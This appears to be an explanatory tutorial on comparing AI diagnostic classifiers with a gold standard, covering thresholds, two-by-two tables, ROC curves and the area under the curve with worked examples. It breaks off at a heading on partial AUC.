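# Comparing an AI Model's Classifications with a Gold Standard: ROC Curves, AUC and Cohen's Kappa

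## Scores, thresholds and the two-by-two table

A diagnostic classification model is a computer program that takes a medical image or a patient's record and scores each finding on a list, with a higher score meaning the finding is more likely. Researchers evaluate the model by comparing its output with answers they already have and treat as correct, called the gold standard or reference standard. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) defines a reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a condition is present. The reference standard must also not use the result of the test being evaluated. For medical images, the gold standard is often the judgement of experts, who also make errors.

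Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis and Cohen's kappa are two widely used methods for comparing a model's classifications with a gold standard. ROC analysis measures the model's performance as the cut-off between "yes" and "no" moves from strict to lenient, and is usually summarized by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). Cohen's kappa measures how much the model and the gold standard agree at a single cut-off, beyond the agreement expected by chance. Both methods use counts from the same kind of two-by-two table.

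### From image to score

In an ordinary neural network, the last layer produces one raw number per finding, which can be positive or negative and of any size. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then converts each raw number z into a score between 0 and 1. A raw 0 becomes 0.5, a raw 2 becomes 0.88 and a raw −3 becomes 0.05. Miao, Rehman and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification*, trained a network of this kind on five findings (mass, nodule, pneumonia, edema and fibrosis), so it produces five scores for each X-ray in one pass.

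Language models that accept images answer in text, so getting a score from them takes an extra step. Wienholt, Hauke and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds*, prompted such models to answer "yes" or "no" to a statement like "the imaging shows a pleural effusion". Before it writes its answer, a language model assigns a probability to every token (word or word fragment) in its vocabulary. Wienholt and colleagues divided the probability of "yes" by the sum of the probabilities of "yes" and "no". If "yes" has probability 0.30 and "no" has 0.60, the score is 0.30/0.90, or 0.33.

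The meaning of a model's scores depends on the task. A binary task has two possible answers, such as whether or not an eye has glaucoma. A multi-class task asks for exactly one answer out of several, such as which of nine tissue types a microscope image shows. The scores in a multi-class task usually sum to one, and the model's answer is the class with the highest score. A multi-label task allows any number of findings in the same case, including none. Chest X-rays are the standard example, and *CentaurMD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the scores for one of them: airspace opacity 0.87, nodule or mass 0.24, fracture 0.08, and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) 0.06. These scores can add up to more than one, in this case 1.25, because the model scores each finding separately.

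The three tasks also lead to different tables. For a multi-class task with C classes, evaluators count cases in a C-by-C grid, with the true class along one side and the predicted class along the other. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) shows this grid beside the two-class version. A multi-label task breaks up into binary ones, so *PulmoSight-XAI* (2026), a chest X-ray model with 14 labels, has 14 separate two-by-two tables. It therefore helps to understand the binary case first.

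### From score to decision

Zhang and colleagues note that experts mostly record a yes or no with no degree of confidence. To compare a model's score with such a label, someone has to choose a threshold. A case counts as positive if its score is at or above the threshold, and negative otherwise. In *ESR Essentials*, Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025) give the example of a case with a score of 0.6, which is positive at a threshold of 0.5 but negative at 0.7, even though the patient and the model are the same.

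The usual default is 0.5, and it is a convention with little behind it. *ModaLens* (2026) used a chest X-ray classifier whose fitted cut-offs run from 0.053 for pneumothorax to 0.327 for lung opacity. By the first of these, a pneumothorax score of 0.06 like the one above would count as positive. (The two models are different ones, so this is only an illustration. A score means something in relation to other scores from the same model for the same finding, and not much otherwise.)

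The default threshold can work very badly. Wienholt and colleagues tested MedGemma-27B, an open medical model from Google, on 668 chest X-rays from the public collection CheXpert, with the majority vote of five radiologists as the gold standard. For the label "No Finding", meaning a normal X-ray, the model recognised none of the normal X-rays at the default threshold. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.005, it recognised 94.5% of them but also called 30.4% of the abnormal ones normal. For "Support Devices" (tubes, pacemakers and the like), the default was too low. The model found 99.4% of the images with a device but also flagged 89.2% of those without one. Raising the threshold to 0.899 reduced these shares to 74.0% and 18.1%. The researchers chose the new thresholds on 234 separate images, so the improvement doesn't come from tuning on the test set, but with so few images the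 exact values are probably unreliable.

A poor result at one threshold can mean that the scores are worthless, or that they are good but the threshold is wrong.

### The four counts and what to compute from them

Once a threshold is set, every case falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is positive according to both the model and the gold standard, and a true negative (TN) is negative according to both. A false positive (FP) is positive according to the model but negative according to the gold standard, and a false negative (FN) is the reverse.

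Suppose a model reads 1,000 X-rays for two findings. One is common, with 500 positives and 500 negatives, and the other is rare, with 50 positives and 950 negatives. Suppose also that the model is equally good at detecting both, meaning that at any threshold it catches the same share of positives and wrongly flags the same share of negatives for both findings.

| Threshold | Share of positives flagged | Share of negatives flagged | Common: TP | Common: FP | Rare: TP | Rare: FP |
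|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0 | 150 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 300 | 10 | 30 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 410 | 50 | 41 | 95 |
| 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 450 | 100 | 45 | 190 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 480 | 200 | 48 | 380 |

At threshold 0.5, the full two-by-two table for the rare finding looks like this:

| | Gold standard positive | Gold standard negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
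| Model positive | 41 (TP) | 95 (FP) | 136 |
| Model negative | 9 (FN) | 855 (TN) | 864 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

All the basic measures are ratios of these counts. The next table gives the measures for both findings at a threshold of 0.5, where N is the total number of cases.

| Measure | Formula | Rare finding | Common finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence (p) | (TP + FN)/N | 0.05 | 0.50 |
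| Sensitivity (t), or recall | TP/(TP + FN) | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| False positive rate (f) | FP/(FP + TN) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Specificity | TN/(FP + TN) = 1 − f | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Flagged rate (q) | (TP + FP)/N | 0.136 | 0.46 |
| Positive predictive value, or precision | TP/(TP + FP) | 0.301 | 0.891 |
| Negative predictive value | TN/(TN + FN) | 0.990 | 0.833 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN)/N | 0.896 | 0.86 |

Sensitivity is calculated only from the positives and the false positive rate only from the negatives. Each uses a single column of the two-by-two table and doesn't depend on how many cases are in the other, which is why each rate is the same for both findings. The two rates need to be read together because a model can easily achieve a perfect value on one alone. A model that flags everyone has a sensitivity of 1, but its false positive rate is also 1. The FDA guidance points out that a test whose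 sensitivity equals its false positive rate has no diagnostic value, since it is equally likely to be positive whether or not the patient has the condition.

In real data, the two rates can still differ between hospitals because some see more hard cases than others. A study that includes only very healthy and very ill people leaves out the hard cases, and the FDA warns that its results will make the test look better than it performs in use.

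The predictive values run along the rows, and they answer the question a doctor has once the model has flagged a patient: how likely is it that the flag is right? Here the mix of cases matters a great deal. The flagged cases consist of the positives that the model catches and the negatives that it wrongly flags, so

q = pt + (1 − p)f,

and the positive predictive value is pt/q. For the rare finding, pt is 0.05 × 0.82 = 0.041 and (1 − p)f is 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095. Fewer than one flag in three is right. For the common finding, with the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate, it is nearly nine in ten. Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, work through a heart screening test that falls in between: with 200 ill people among 1,000, a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.125, the positive predictive value is 0.615.

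The false positive rate is the share of negatives that the model flags. For the rare finding it is 10%, but the 95 false positives make up 70% of the flags. That second figure is one minus the positive predictive value. People who hear "a false positive rate of 10%" easily take it to mean that 10% of flags are false.

A reader can rebuild the two-by-two table from the number of positives, the number of negatives, the sensitivity and the specificity. Under STARD 2015, the reporting standard for diagnostic studies, authors should still report the table itself. Many do not publish even enough to rebuild it, according to the systematic review *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*.

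### Why accuracy is not enough

Accuracy, the share of all cases that the model classifies correctly, can be misleading when a finding is rare. At threshold 0.5, the model's accuracy for the rare finding is (41 + 855)/1,000 = 0.896. A model that never flagged anyone would have a higher accuracy, 0.95, because it would be right about all 950 negatives. But it would miss all 50 positives, while the first model finds 41 of them.

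Accuracy equals pt + (1 − p)(1 − f), an average of sensitivity and specificity weighted by prevalence. At a prevalence of 5%, specificity carries 95% of the weight. Compared with never flagging, each true positive adds one correct answer and each false positive removes one. With 41 true positives and 95 false positives, the real model gets 896 cases right instead of 950. In general, a model is more accurate than never flagging only if more than half of its flags are right, and when findings are rare, even a good model's flags are often mostly wrong.

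Accuracy is an equally bad guide for choosing the threshold. Of the five thresholds in the example, 0.9 gives the highest accuracy for the rare finding (0.965), but the model then misses 35 of the 50 patients who have it.

In 1884 Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. Of his 2,803 forecasts, 100 predicted a tornado, and 28 of those were right. He missed 23 tornadoes and correctly predicted none 2,680 times, so 96.6% of his forecasts were correct. Two months later, as *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time. He saw that it was a fallacy to treat the two kinds of forecast as equally difficult when tornadoes are so rare.

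A 2026 review of AI for cervical cancer, *A comprehensive study on cervical cancer diagnosis using deep learning*, found that studies in that field also generally relied on accuracy, although fewer than 5% of screening samples may show the lesions that matter. Klontzas and colleagues describe a detector for pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), cleared by regulators in both Europe and the United States, with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 95%. In a hospital where 3% of the scans show an unsuspected embolism, its accuracy is 95%, lower than the 97% that a detector would score by never flagging anyone, and 63% of its flags are false alarms. In a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives, which Klontzas and colleagues say is typical of studies for regulatory approval, only about 5% of its flags would be false alarms.

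Klontzas and colleagues conclude that such a hospital should not deploy the detector, which may be too hasty. The detector finds 94% of the clots, and whether 63% false alarms is too many depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed clot. Accuracy cannot settle this, because it counts both errors equally.

A better measure should at least give no credit to a forecaster who always gives the same answer. Gilbert subtracted the hits expected by chance. Finley made 100 tornado forecasts, and tornadoes occurred in 51 of the 2,803 cases. Random guessing would produce 100 × 51/2,803, or about 1.8 hits on average, so nearly all of Finley's 28 hits were beyond chance. The philosopher C. S. Peirce, also in 1884, instead subtracted the false positive rate from the sensitivity. This gives zero for always flagging or never flagging, and 0.523 for Finley. For the invented model at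 threshold 0.5, it gives 0.72 on both findings, although accuracy was higher on the rare one.

Both remedies still use a single table, and therefore a single threshold. Lowering the invented model's threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 detects four more patients with the rare condition but also produces 95 more false alarms. Seeing this trade-off requires comparing tables from several thresholds.

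## The ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the sensitivity t (vertical axis) against the false positive rate f (horizontal axis) for every threshold. Each threshold gives one point, called its operating point, and the curve joins these points from the strictest threshold to the most lenient.

The name comes from radar, where a receiver picks up a varying voltage and someone has to decide whether it contains the echo of an aircraft or only noise. *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering* (Wichchukit and O'Mahony, 2010) links this problem to the development of radar between 1938 and 1945. *The theory of signal detectability* (Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, 1954) later worked out which receiver an observer should use to make the decision. *Proper likelihood ratio based ROC curves for general binary classification problems* (Sacchetto and Gasparini, 2018) dates the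 term "ROC" to the 1950s. Medical researchers took up the method in the early 1970s, according to *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values*.

### Drawing the curve

The ROC curve starts at the bottom left corner, (0, 0), where the threshold is above every score and the model flags no cases. The threshold then moves down past one case at a time, from the highest score to the lowest. Each positive case moves the curve up by one divided by the number of positives, and each negative case moves it right by one divided by the number of negatives. After the last case, the curve reaches (1, 1).

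The rare finding in the running example has 50 positives and 950 negatives, so each positive moves the curve up by 0.02 and each negative moves it right by about 0.001. The 15 highest-scoring cases are all positive, so the curve first goes straight up to 0.30. The next 34 cases, 15 positive and 19 negative, take it to (0.02, 0.60). It then passes through (0.10, 0.82), (0.20, 0.90) and (0.40, 0.96), and ends with a long, nearly flat stretch to (1, 1).

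No threshold can separate positives and negatives with the same score, so the curve has to pass them all at once, in a straight diagonal line. If the 4 positives and 95 negatives that score between 0.3 and 0.5 all scored exactly 0.4, the curve would run straight from (0.10, 0.82) to (0.20, 0.90). A program that stepped through the tied cases one by one, positives first, would draw the curve up to (0.10, 0.90) before turning right, which would make the model look better than it is.

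### Reading the curve

The top left corner of the plot represents perfect performance, where the model flags every positive case and no negative ones. On the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the sensitivity equals the false positive rate. A model that ignores the image and flags 30% of cases at random falls, on average, at (0.30, 0.30). A point below the diagonal is worse than guessing, but swapping every yes and no moves it above the diagonal. For example, (0.60, 0.20) becomes (0.40, 0.80). If a whole curve lies well below the diagonal, the labels may be coded the wrong way round, which is worth checking.

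The slope of the ROC curve between two thresholds is the likelihood ratio for scores in that range, which is how many times as common those scores are among positives as among negatives. This is because the curve rises by the share of positives that score in the range and moves right by the share of negatives that do.

| Score | Share of positives | Share of negatives | Slope (likelihood ratio) |
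|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 0.30 | 0 | infinite |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 2.75 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.3 |
| Below 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.07 |

The odds after the test are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. For the rare finding, the odds beforehand are 1 to 19. A score between 0.5 and 0.7 has a likelihood ratio of 2.75, so the odds become 11 to 76, a probability of 13%. For the common finding, the odds beforehand are even, and the same score gives a probability of 73%.

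In this example the slope falls all the way along the curve, so a higher score is always stronger evidence that a case is positive. Sacchetto and Gasparini argue that every ROC curve should have this shape, and complain that researchers keep using curves that don't. They base this on the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933), which implies that ranking cases by likelihood ratio gives the highest possible sensitivity at every false positive rate.

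They also construct a measurement for which ranking cases by the raw value is not optimal. Among negatives, the values are spread evenly between 0 and 3. Among positives, 1/18 of the values lie between 0 and 1, 10/18 between 1 and 2, and 7/18 between 2 and 3. A value between 1 and 2 is therefore stronger evidence of a positive than a value above 2, and a threshold on the raw value produces a curve with a dent in it. At a false positive rate of one third, the sensitivity is 0.39. Flagging the values between 1 and 2 first would raise it to 0.56.

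A cruder repair doesn't require knowing the distributions. We toss a coin for each patient and flag the patient only if the coin lands heads and the value is above 1. Always using the threshold of 1 would give the point (0.67, 0.94), so adding the coin toss gives, on average, the point halfway between that and (0, 0), which is (0.33, 0.47). Using a weighted coin to choose between two operating points can give any other point on the straight line between them. Bridging every dent this way gives the convex hull of the curve, which has the shape of a string stretched tightly over the top of it.

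Evaluators can also draw one convex hull over the curves of several models. A model whose curve lies entirely below that hull is never the best choice, whatever the prevalence and the relative harm of the two types of error. Some points on the hull can only be reached by choosing at random between two thresholds or models. Few hospitals would decide who gets a follow-up scan that way, so the hull is more useful for comparing models than for running one. In a small test set, some dents in a curve are noise, and bridging them makes the model look better than it is.

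### When one curve lies above another

One curve dominates another if it is higher at some false positive rates and lower at none. If two curves cross, which model is better depends on how many false alarms are acceptable. The model in the example has a sensitivity of 0.60 at a false positive rate of 0.02 and 0.90 at a rate of 0.20. A hypothetical rival has sensitivities of 0.50 and 0.93 at the same rates. The original model is better for a clinic that can tolerate very few false alarms, and the rival is better for one that can follow up a fifth of its healthy patients.

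ROC curves can also cross by chance because of sampling variation. Verbakel, Steyerberg and colleagues (2020), in *ROC curves for clinical prediction models part 1*, simulated a single model on 100 data sets at each of four sample sizes. The curves varied enormously with 50 patients and still varied considerably with 500.

Dominance shows less than it seems to, because it compares models at the same false positive rate, and the same threshold usually gives two models different false positive rates. Verbakel and colleagues simulated 100,000 patients, half of them ill, and compared a model that used one marker with a model that used two. Each marker followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean was 0.8 higher in ill patients. The two-marker model's curve dominated the one-marker model's curve.

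With these distributions, if both models flag everyone whose risk is at least 20%, the one-marker model has a sensitivity of 98% and a false positive rate of 91%, while the two-marker model has a sensitivity of 96% and a false positive rate of 75%. The two-marker model is clearly better, but a hospital that switched to it and kept the old threshold would miss more ill patients. The hospital would have to lower the threshold to get the benefit of the new model without missing more of them.

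### Prevalence and case mix

The two findings in the running example have the same ROC curve, although one is ten times as common as the other. The reason is in the equations for the curve, which *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images* derives from two score distributions, one for each class. Let G₊(c) be the share of positives that score below c, and G₋(c) the share of negatives that do. At threshold c, the operating point is

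t = 1 − G₊(c) and f = 1 − G₋(c).

Prevalence appears in neither equation. If evaluators discarded 900 of the 950 negatives at random, the prevalence would rise from 5% to 50%, but the curve would stay the same apart from noise and coarser steps.

This holds only if the two score distributions stay fixed. That is a safe assumption when the evaluators change the prevalence by sampling, as in this case, but much less safe when the prevalence differs because the patients are different.

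Suppose half of the 50 positives have advanced disease and half have early disease, while half of the negatives are healthy and half have another lung disease that looks similar. At threshold 0.5, the model catches 96% of the advanced cases and 68% of the early ones, for an overall sensitivity of 82%. Its false positive rate is 4% among the healthy patients and 16% among those with the other disease. A second hospital has the same prevalence, but 80% of its positives are early cases and 80% of its negatives have the other disease. Its sensitivity is 0.2 × 0.96 + 0.8 × 0.68 = 0.736, and its false positive rate is 0.2 × 0.04 + 0.8 × 0.16 = 0.136. The operating point moves down and to the right, from (0.10, 0.82) to (0.136, 0.736), even though the model, threshold and prevalence are the same.

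In practice, prevalence and case mix often change together. A smaller share of people are ill in a screening programme than in a specialist clinic, and their illness tends to be at an earlier stage. We therefore can't conclude from the equations that a curve from the clinic applies to the programme.

A lower curve at a new hospital may therefore mean that the patients are harder to classify or that the model suits them less well. *Model-Based ROC Curve* describes a way to distinguish these explanations when the scores are meant as probabilities. It computes the curve that the new patients would produce if the model's probabilities were correct, counting a patient with a predicted probability of 0.3 as 0.3 of a positive and 0.7 of a negative. If the observed curve matches this one, case mix is enough to explain the drop. A clear gap suggests that the probabilities are wrong for these patients.

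### What the plot leaves out

An ordinary ROC plot does not show the thresholds. Verbakel and colleagues looked for ROC curves in 86 studies: 52 had curves with no thresholds marked, only one had several marked, and 33 had no curve. Without these marks, a reader can see that the model reaches (0.10, 0.82) at some threshold, but not which one.

The ROC curve also leaves out the counts. The point (0.10, 0.82) represents 41 true positives and 95 false positives for the rare finding, but 410 true positives and 50 false positives for the common one. A variant of the plot, the total operating characteristic, shows the number of flagged cases on the horizontal axis and the number of true positives on the vertical axis, so the two findings would look very different on it.

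The ROC curve also doesn't show calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, because it depends only on the order of the scores. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often use a threshold of 10% to decide on advanced surgery. If a programming error divided every probability by 100, the ROC curve would stay the same, but no patient could score above 1%, so none would reach the threshold for advanced surgery.

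Verbakel and colleagues recommend a "classification plot", which has the threshold on the horizontal axis and separate lines for sensitivity and the false positive rate. In the running example, sensitivity falls from 0.96 at threshold 0.1 to 0.82 at 0.5 and 0.30 at 0.9, while the false positive rate falls from 0.40 to 0.10 and then to 0 at the same thresholds.

Their own case study shows why this helps. After chemotherapy for testicular cancer, some patients still have tumour in their lymph nodes and need surgery, while others have only dead tissue and should be spared it. A model with three predictors had an area under the ROC curve of 0.77 on 550 new patients. But at a risk threshold of 20%, which earlier work had suggested as reasonable, its specificity was 7%, meaning it would have spared only 7 in 100 of the patients who didn't need the operation. Adding two blood markers raised this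 to 16 in 100, and sensitivity was 99% with or without them.

Classification plots are about as unstable as ROC curves in small samples, and one plot can show two models only if their scores mean the same thing. Two blood tests measured in different units have no meaningful common threshold, but an ROC plot can still compare them. For such markers, *Interrelationships Among Sensitivity, Precision, Accuracy, Specificity and Predictive Values in Bioassays* combines the ROC curve with additional curves that show the cut-offs.

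Verbakel and colleagues argue that the ROC curve adds nothing to the area under it as a measure of how well a model separates the two groups. Van Calster and colleagues say that showing the curve isn't wrong, but that in their experience it adds little useful information. The stronger claim is probably right for a study of 50 patients, but it goes too far for large test sets. Two models with the same area can differ greatly in sensitivity at a false positive rate of 2%, and with thousands of positives and negatives such a difference is unlikely to be noise.

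### Yes-or-no answers and coarse scores

Some models give only a yes or no, which makes a single operating point. Software will still draw a "curve" from it by joining the point to the two corners with straight lines. The area under the first line is a triangle of ft/2, and the area under the second is (1 − f)(t + 1)/2. Together they come to

(t + 1 − f)/2.

If a researcher rounds a model's scores to yes or no before computing the area under the ROC curve, the result is the average of sensitivity and specificity at one threshold. This is not comparable with the area under a full curve, and it makes the model look worse by an amount that depends on the threshold. The model in the example gets (0.82 + 0.90)/2 = 0.86 at threshold 0.5, 0.79 at 0.7 and 0.65 at 0.9, while the curve through all five thresholds has an area of 0.926.

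The mistake matters most when a model with scores is compared with one without. Suppose a language model answers only yes or no, with a sensitivity of 0.65 and a false positive rate of 0.02. Its area is 0.815, far below the scoring model's 0.926. But at that false positive rate the scoring model reaches a sensitivity of only 0.60, so the language model is better there. The fair comparison is to plot the language model's single point and see whether it lies above or below the scoring model's curve.

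Researchers who study human judgement faced the same problem long before language models. Wichchukit and O'Mahony describe a taster checking food for slight rancidity, who detects 68% of the rancid samples but also calls 30% of the others rancid. The experimenter can make the taster more or less willing to say "rancid", for example by changing how often rancid samples come up, and each change gives another point on the curve. Metz (1979), in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*, also used a variable decision threshold to explain ROC analysis of medical images.

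To save effort, radiology studies usually ask readers to rate their confidence, as *Experimental system for measurement of radiologists' performance by visual search task* explains. Six confidence levels give up to five points on the ROC curve between its corners. The cases have to be fairly hard, because readers choose only the highest or lowest level for obvious ones, which leaves no points in between.

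Coarse ratings also reduce the measured area somewhat, because the straight lines between a few points pass below the full curve. If the model in the example reported only "high" (0.7 or more), "medium" (0.3 to 0.7) or "low", its area would be 0.901. That is closer to the 0.926 from the full scores than the 0.86 from yes-or-no answers with a cutoff of 0.5, but it is still too low.

The same options exist for language models. We can ask the model to state its confidence, but if it mostly gives a few round numbers, many scores will be tied. We can also ask the same question ten times and use the share of "yes" answers as the score. This allows eleven different scores, but a model that gives the same answer every time will still produce a single point. Prompting the model to be stricter or more lenient is like changing the taster's willingness, but a new prompt may change more than the threshold.

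Reading the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly, as Wienholt and colleagues did in 2026, avoids most of these problems where the developer makes the probabilities available. Their results for MedGemma show how much a yes-or-no answer alone can understate a model's ability to separate positive from negative cases. For "No Finding", sensitivity was zero at the default threshold, so the single-point area could not exceed 0.5, the value for guessing. Lowering the threshold raised the area to 0.82 without any change in the model's scores. For "Support Devices", moving the threshold raised the area from 0.55 to 0.78.

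## The area under the ROC curve

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarizes the curve as one number between 0 and 1. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, because its curve runs along the left and top edges of the plot and the whole square lies beneath it. Guessing gives the diagonal, and the area under it is 0.5. Medical papers often call the AUC the c statistic, and banks prefer the Gini coefficient, 2 × AUC − 1, which is 0 for guessing.

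When a curve consists of straight lines between known points, its area is a row of trapezoids. Each has an area equal to its width times the average of the sensitivities at its two ends. For the running example, the calculation looks like this:

| False positive rate | Width | Average sensitivity | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.0090 |
| 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.0568 |
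| 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.0860 |
| 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.1860 |
| 0.40 to 1 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.5880 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.9258 |

The AUC is 0.926 for both the rare and the common finding because they have the same curve. The plot is one unit wide, so 0.926 is also the model's average sensitivity if every false positive rate counts equally. Almost two thirds of the area comes from the last row, where the model flags at least 40% of the patients who don't have the finding, and few clinics would use it at such a high false positive rate.

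### The area as a probability

The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. To see why, suppose there are n₊ positives and n₋ negatives, and no two cases have the same score. The curve moves right by 1/n₋ for each negative, so the area beneath it consists of n₋ columns of that width. The height of each column is the sensitivity when the threshold reaches that negative, which is the share of positives that score higher. The total area is therefore the average of this share over all negatives, which equals the number of positive-negative pairs in which the positive scores higher, divided by the total number of pairs, n₊n₋.

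If a positive and a negative have the same score, the curve moves diagonally past both. The diagonal cuts the corresponding rectangle in half, so a tied pair counts as half a win.

For the rare finding there are 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs. If all scores between two neighbouring thresholds in the example count as tied, the positive case has the higher score in 42,370 pairs, the same score in 3,211 and the lower score in 1,919. The AUC is (42,370 + 3,211/2)/47,500, which is again 0.9258.

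Statisticians already had a name for the top half of this fraction. The Mann–Whitney statistic U, also known in a slightly different form as the Wilcoxon statistic, tests whether values in one group tend to be higher than values in another, and it counts exactly these wins and half-wins. So

AUC = U/(n₊n₋).

This also gives a quick way to compute the AUC. We rank all 1,000 cases from the lowest score to the highest, giving tied cases their average rank, and add up the ranks of the 50 positives to get 45,250.5. Subtracting the smallest possible sum, 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275, leaves U = 43,975.5.

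Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*, explained this equivalence to radiologists. In their example, a reader rated 109 CT scans, 58 normal and 51 abnormal, on a five-point scale. Under the Wilcoxon calculation, the abnormal scan was rated higher in 2,642 of the 2,958 pairs, counting each tie as half, which is a proportion of 0.893. The trapezoidal rule gave the same area. A smooth curve fitted on the assumption of normally distributed ratings had an area of 0.911, slightly higher, as is usual with coarse ratings. The probability interpretation does not depend on that assumption.

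### What the AUC does not mean

AUC is different from accuracy, which is the percentage of patients a model classifies correctly. The model has an AUC of 0.926, but at a threshold of 0.5 its accuracy is 89.6% for the rare finding and 86% for the common one. A model that never flags anyone has an accuracy of 95% for the rare finding and an AUC of 0.5.

The AUC measures how well the model ranks pairs of patients, one with the finding and one without. A doctor normally has one patient and doesn't know whether that patient has the finding, so the AUC doesn't give the chance that a diagnosis is correct either. At a threshold of 0.5, only 30% of the model's flags for the rare finding are correct.

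The AUC isn't a measure of agreement with experts either. Suppose that every positive scores between 0.3 and 0.4 and every negative scores lower. The AUC is 1, but at the usual threshold of 0.5 the model flags no one and contradicts the experts on every positive case. (Cohen's kappa, which does measure agreement, would be 0 here. Plotting kappa over all thresholds gives another curve, with an area of its own.)

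Like the ROC curve, the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score in the running example by 100, or squaring it, leaves the AUC at 0.926. Van Calster and colleagues therefore classify the AUC as "semi-proper", meaning that no wrong set of probabilities can be expected to beat the correct ones, but many will do equally well.

The AUC also depends on which negatives are in the test set. If the evaluators added 950 healthy volunteers who all scored below every positive, this would add 47,500 correct comparisons and raise the AUC to 0.963. The model would be no better at distinguishing ill patients from patients who look similar but don't have the illness.

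An average of AUCs from different models is even harder to interpret. *Systematic reviews of medical machine learning* (2026) argues that pooling AUCs across studies is usually inappropriate unless the studies test the same model on different samples.

### "Good" and "excellent"

Researchers often describe an AUC in words, but they use different words for the same value. *Automated diagnosis and classification of metacarpal and phalangeal fractures* (2024), a study of an AI system that detects hand fractures, calls an AUC of 0.85 "excellent". *Determining the quality of life-aged care consumer threshold* calls the same value "good", *Identifying the Oxidative Stress-related Hub Genes in Dilated Cardiomyopathy by Bioinformatics Analysis* calls it "outstanding", and *Logging-data-driven lithology identification of conglomerate reservoir*, which classifies rock, calls it only "moderate accuracy".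 An AUC of 0.65 is "poor" on the aged-care scale but "acceptable" in *Determinants of early lactation failure in mothers of moderately preterm neonates*.

White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, found no clear origin for the boundaries between these grades and concluded that they have no scientific basis. They suspected that the boundaries tempt researchers to re-analyse their data until a model's AUC exceeds one. To test this, they extracted 306,888 AUC values from abstracts in PubMed, the main database of medical papers, and compared their distribution with a smooth curve. Clearly more values than expected fell just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and fewer fell just below. These differences amounted to thousands of results.

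Journals that prefer impressive results could produce some of this pattern. But White and colleagues found a similar one in *PLOS ONE*, which says it doesn't select papers for novelty or impact, and this suggests that authors are responsible. The histogram can't show which papers are affected or how much any paper's AUC is inflated. The same abstracts also contained obvious misreadings, including AUCs presented as sensitivities and a "highest" AUC of 0.5.

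Even an unbiased AUC doesn't justify such a grade. The model for testicular cancer described earlier would count as "acceptable" on the scale used in the fracture study, although at the suggested threshold it would have spared very few patients an unnecessary operation. Van Calster and colleagues say that no AUC value shows that a model is useful, because usefulness depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A grade also doesn't show how the researchers obtained the AUC. In the review *Diabetic Foot Ulcer Classification Models Using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Techniques*, 51% of the AUCs were at least 0.8, but all the studies had a high risk of bias, and in most of them the researchers tested their model on the same database they had trained it on.

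### Two models with the same area

Models with the same AUC can suit different jobs. The rival model from the previous section, with its remaining points filled in, has exactly the same area as the original one:

| False positive rate | Sensitivity, original | Sensitivity, rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
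| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AUC | 0.926 | 0.926 |

Suppose a hospital uses a model to confirm the rare finding before an operation and will accept false alarms for only 2% of the patients without the finding. Both models then produce 19 false alarms, but the original finds 30 of the 50 patients who have it and the rival 25. *Diagnostic tests 3*, a note on statistics for doctors, explains that a screening programme for cancer, by contrast, accepts many false positives to catch most cases, and a further test can then eliminate the false positives. If a screening programme for the rare finding has to find 48 of the 50 patients, the original model produces 380 false alarms and the rival 304.

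The ROC curves of models of similar quality often cross. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, cites a comparison of several methods on ten data sets in which one method dominated the others on only one data set.

A model with a higher AUC can still be the worse choice at a particular threshold. Van Calster (2020) describes two models whose curves have different shapes. At a risk threshold of 20%, the model with the higher AUC had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 19.1%, compared with 96.7% and 26.4% for the other. The second model was the better choice at that threshold because it correctly classified many more healthy patients and missed hardly any more ill ones.

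### Partial AUC

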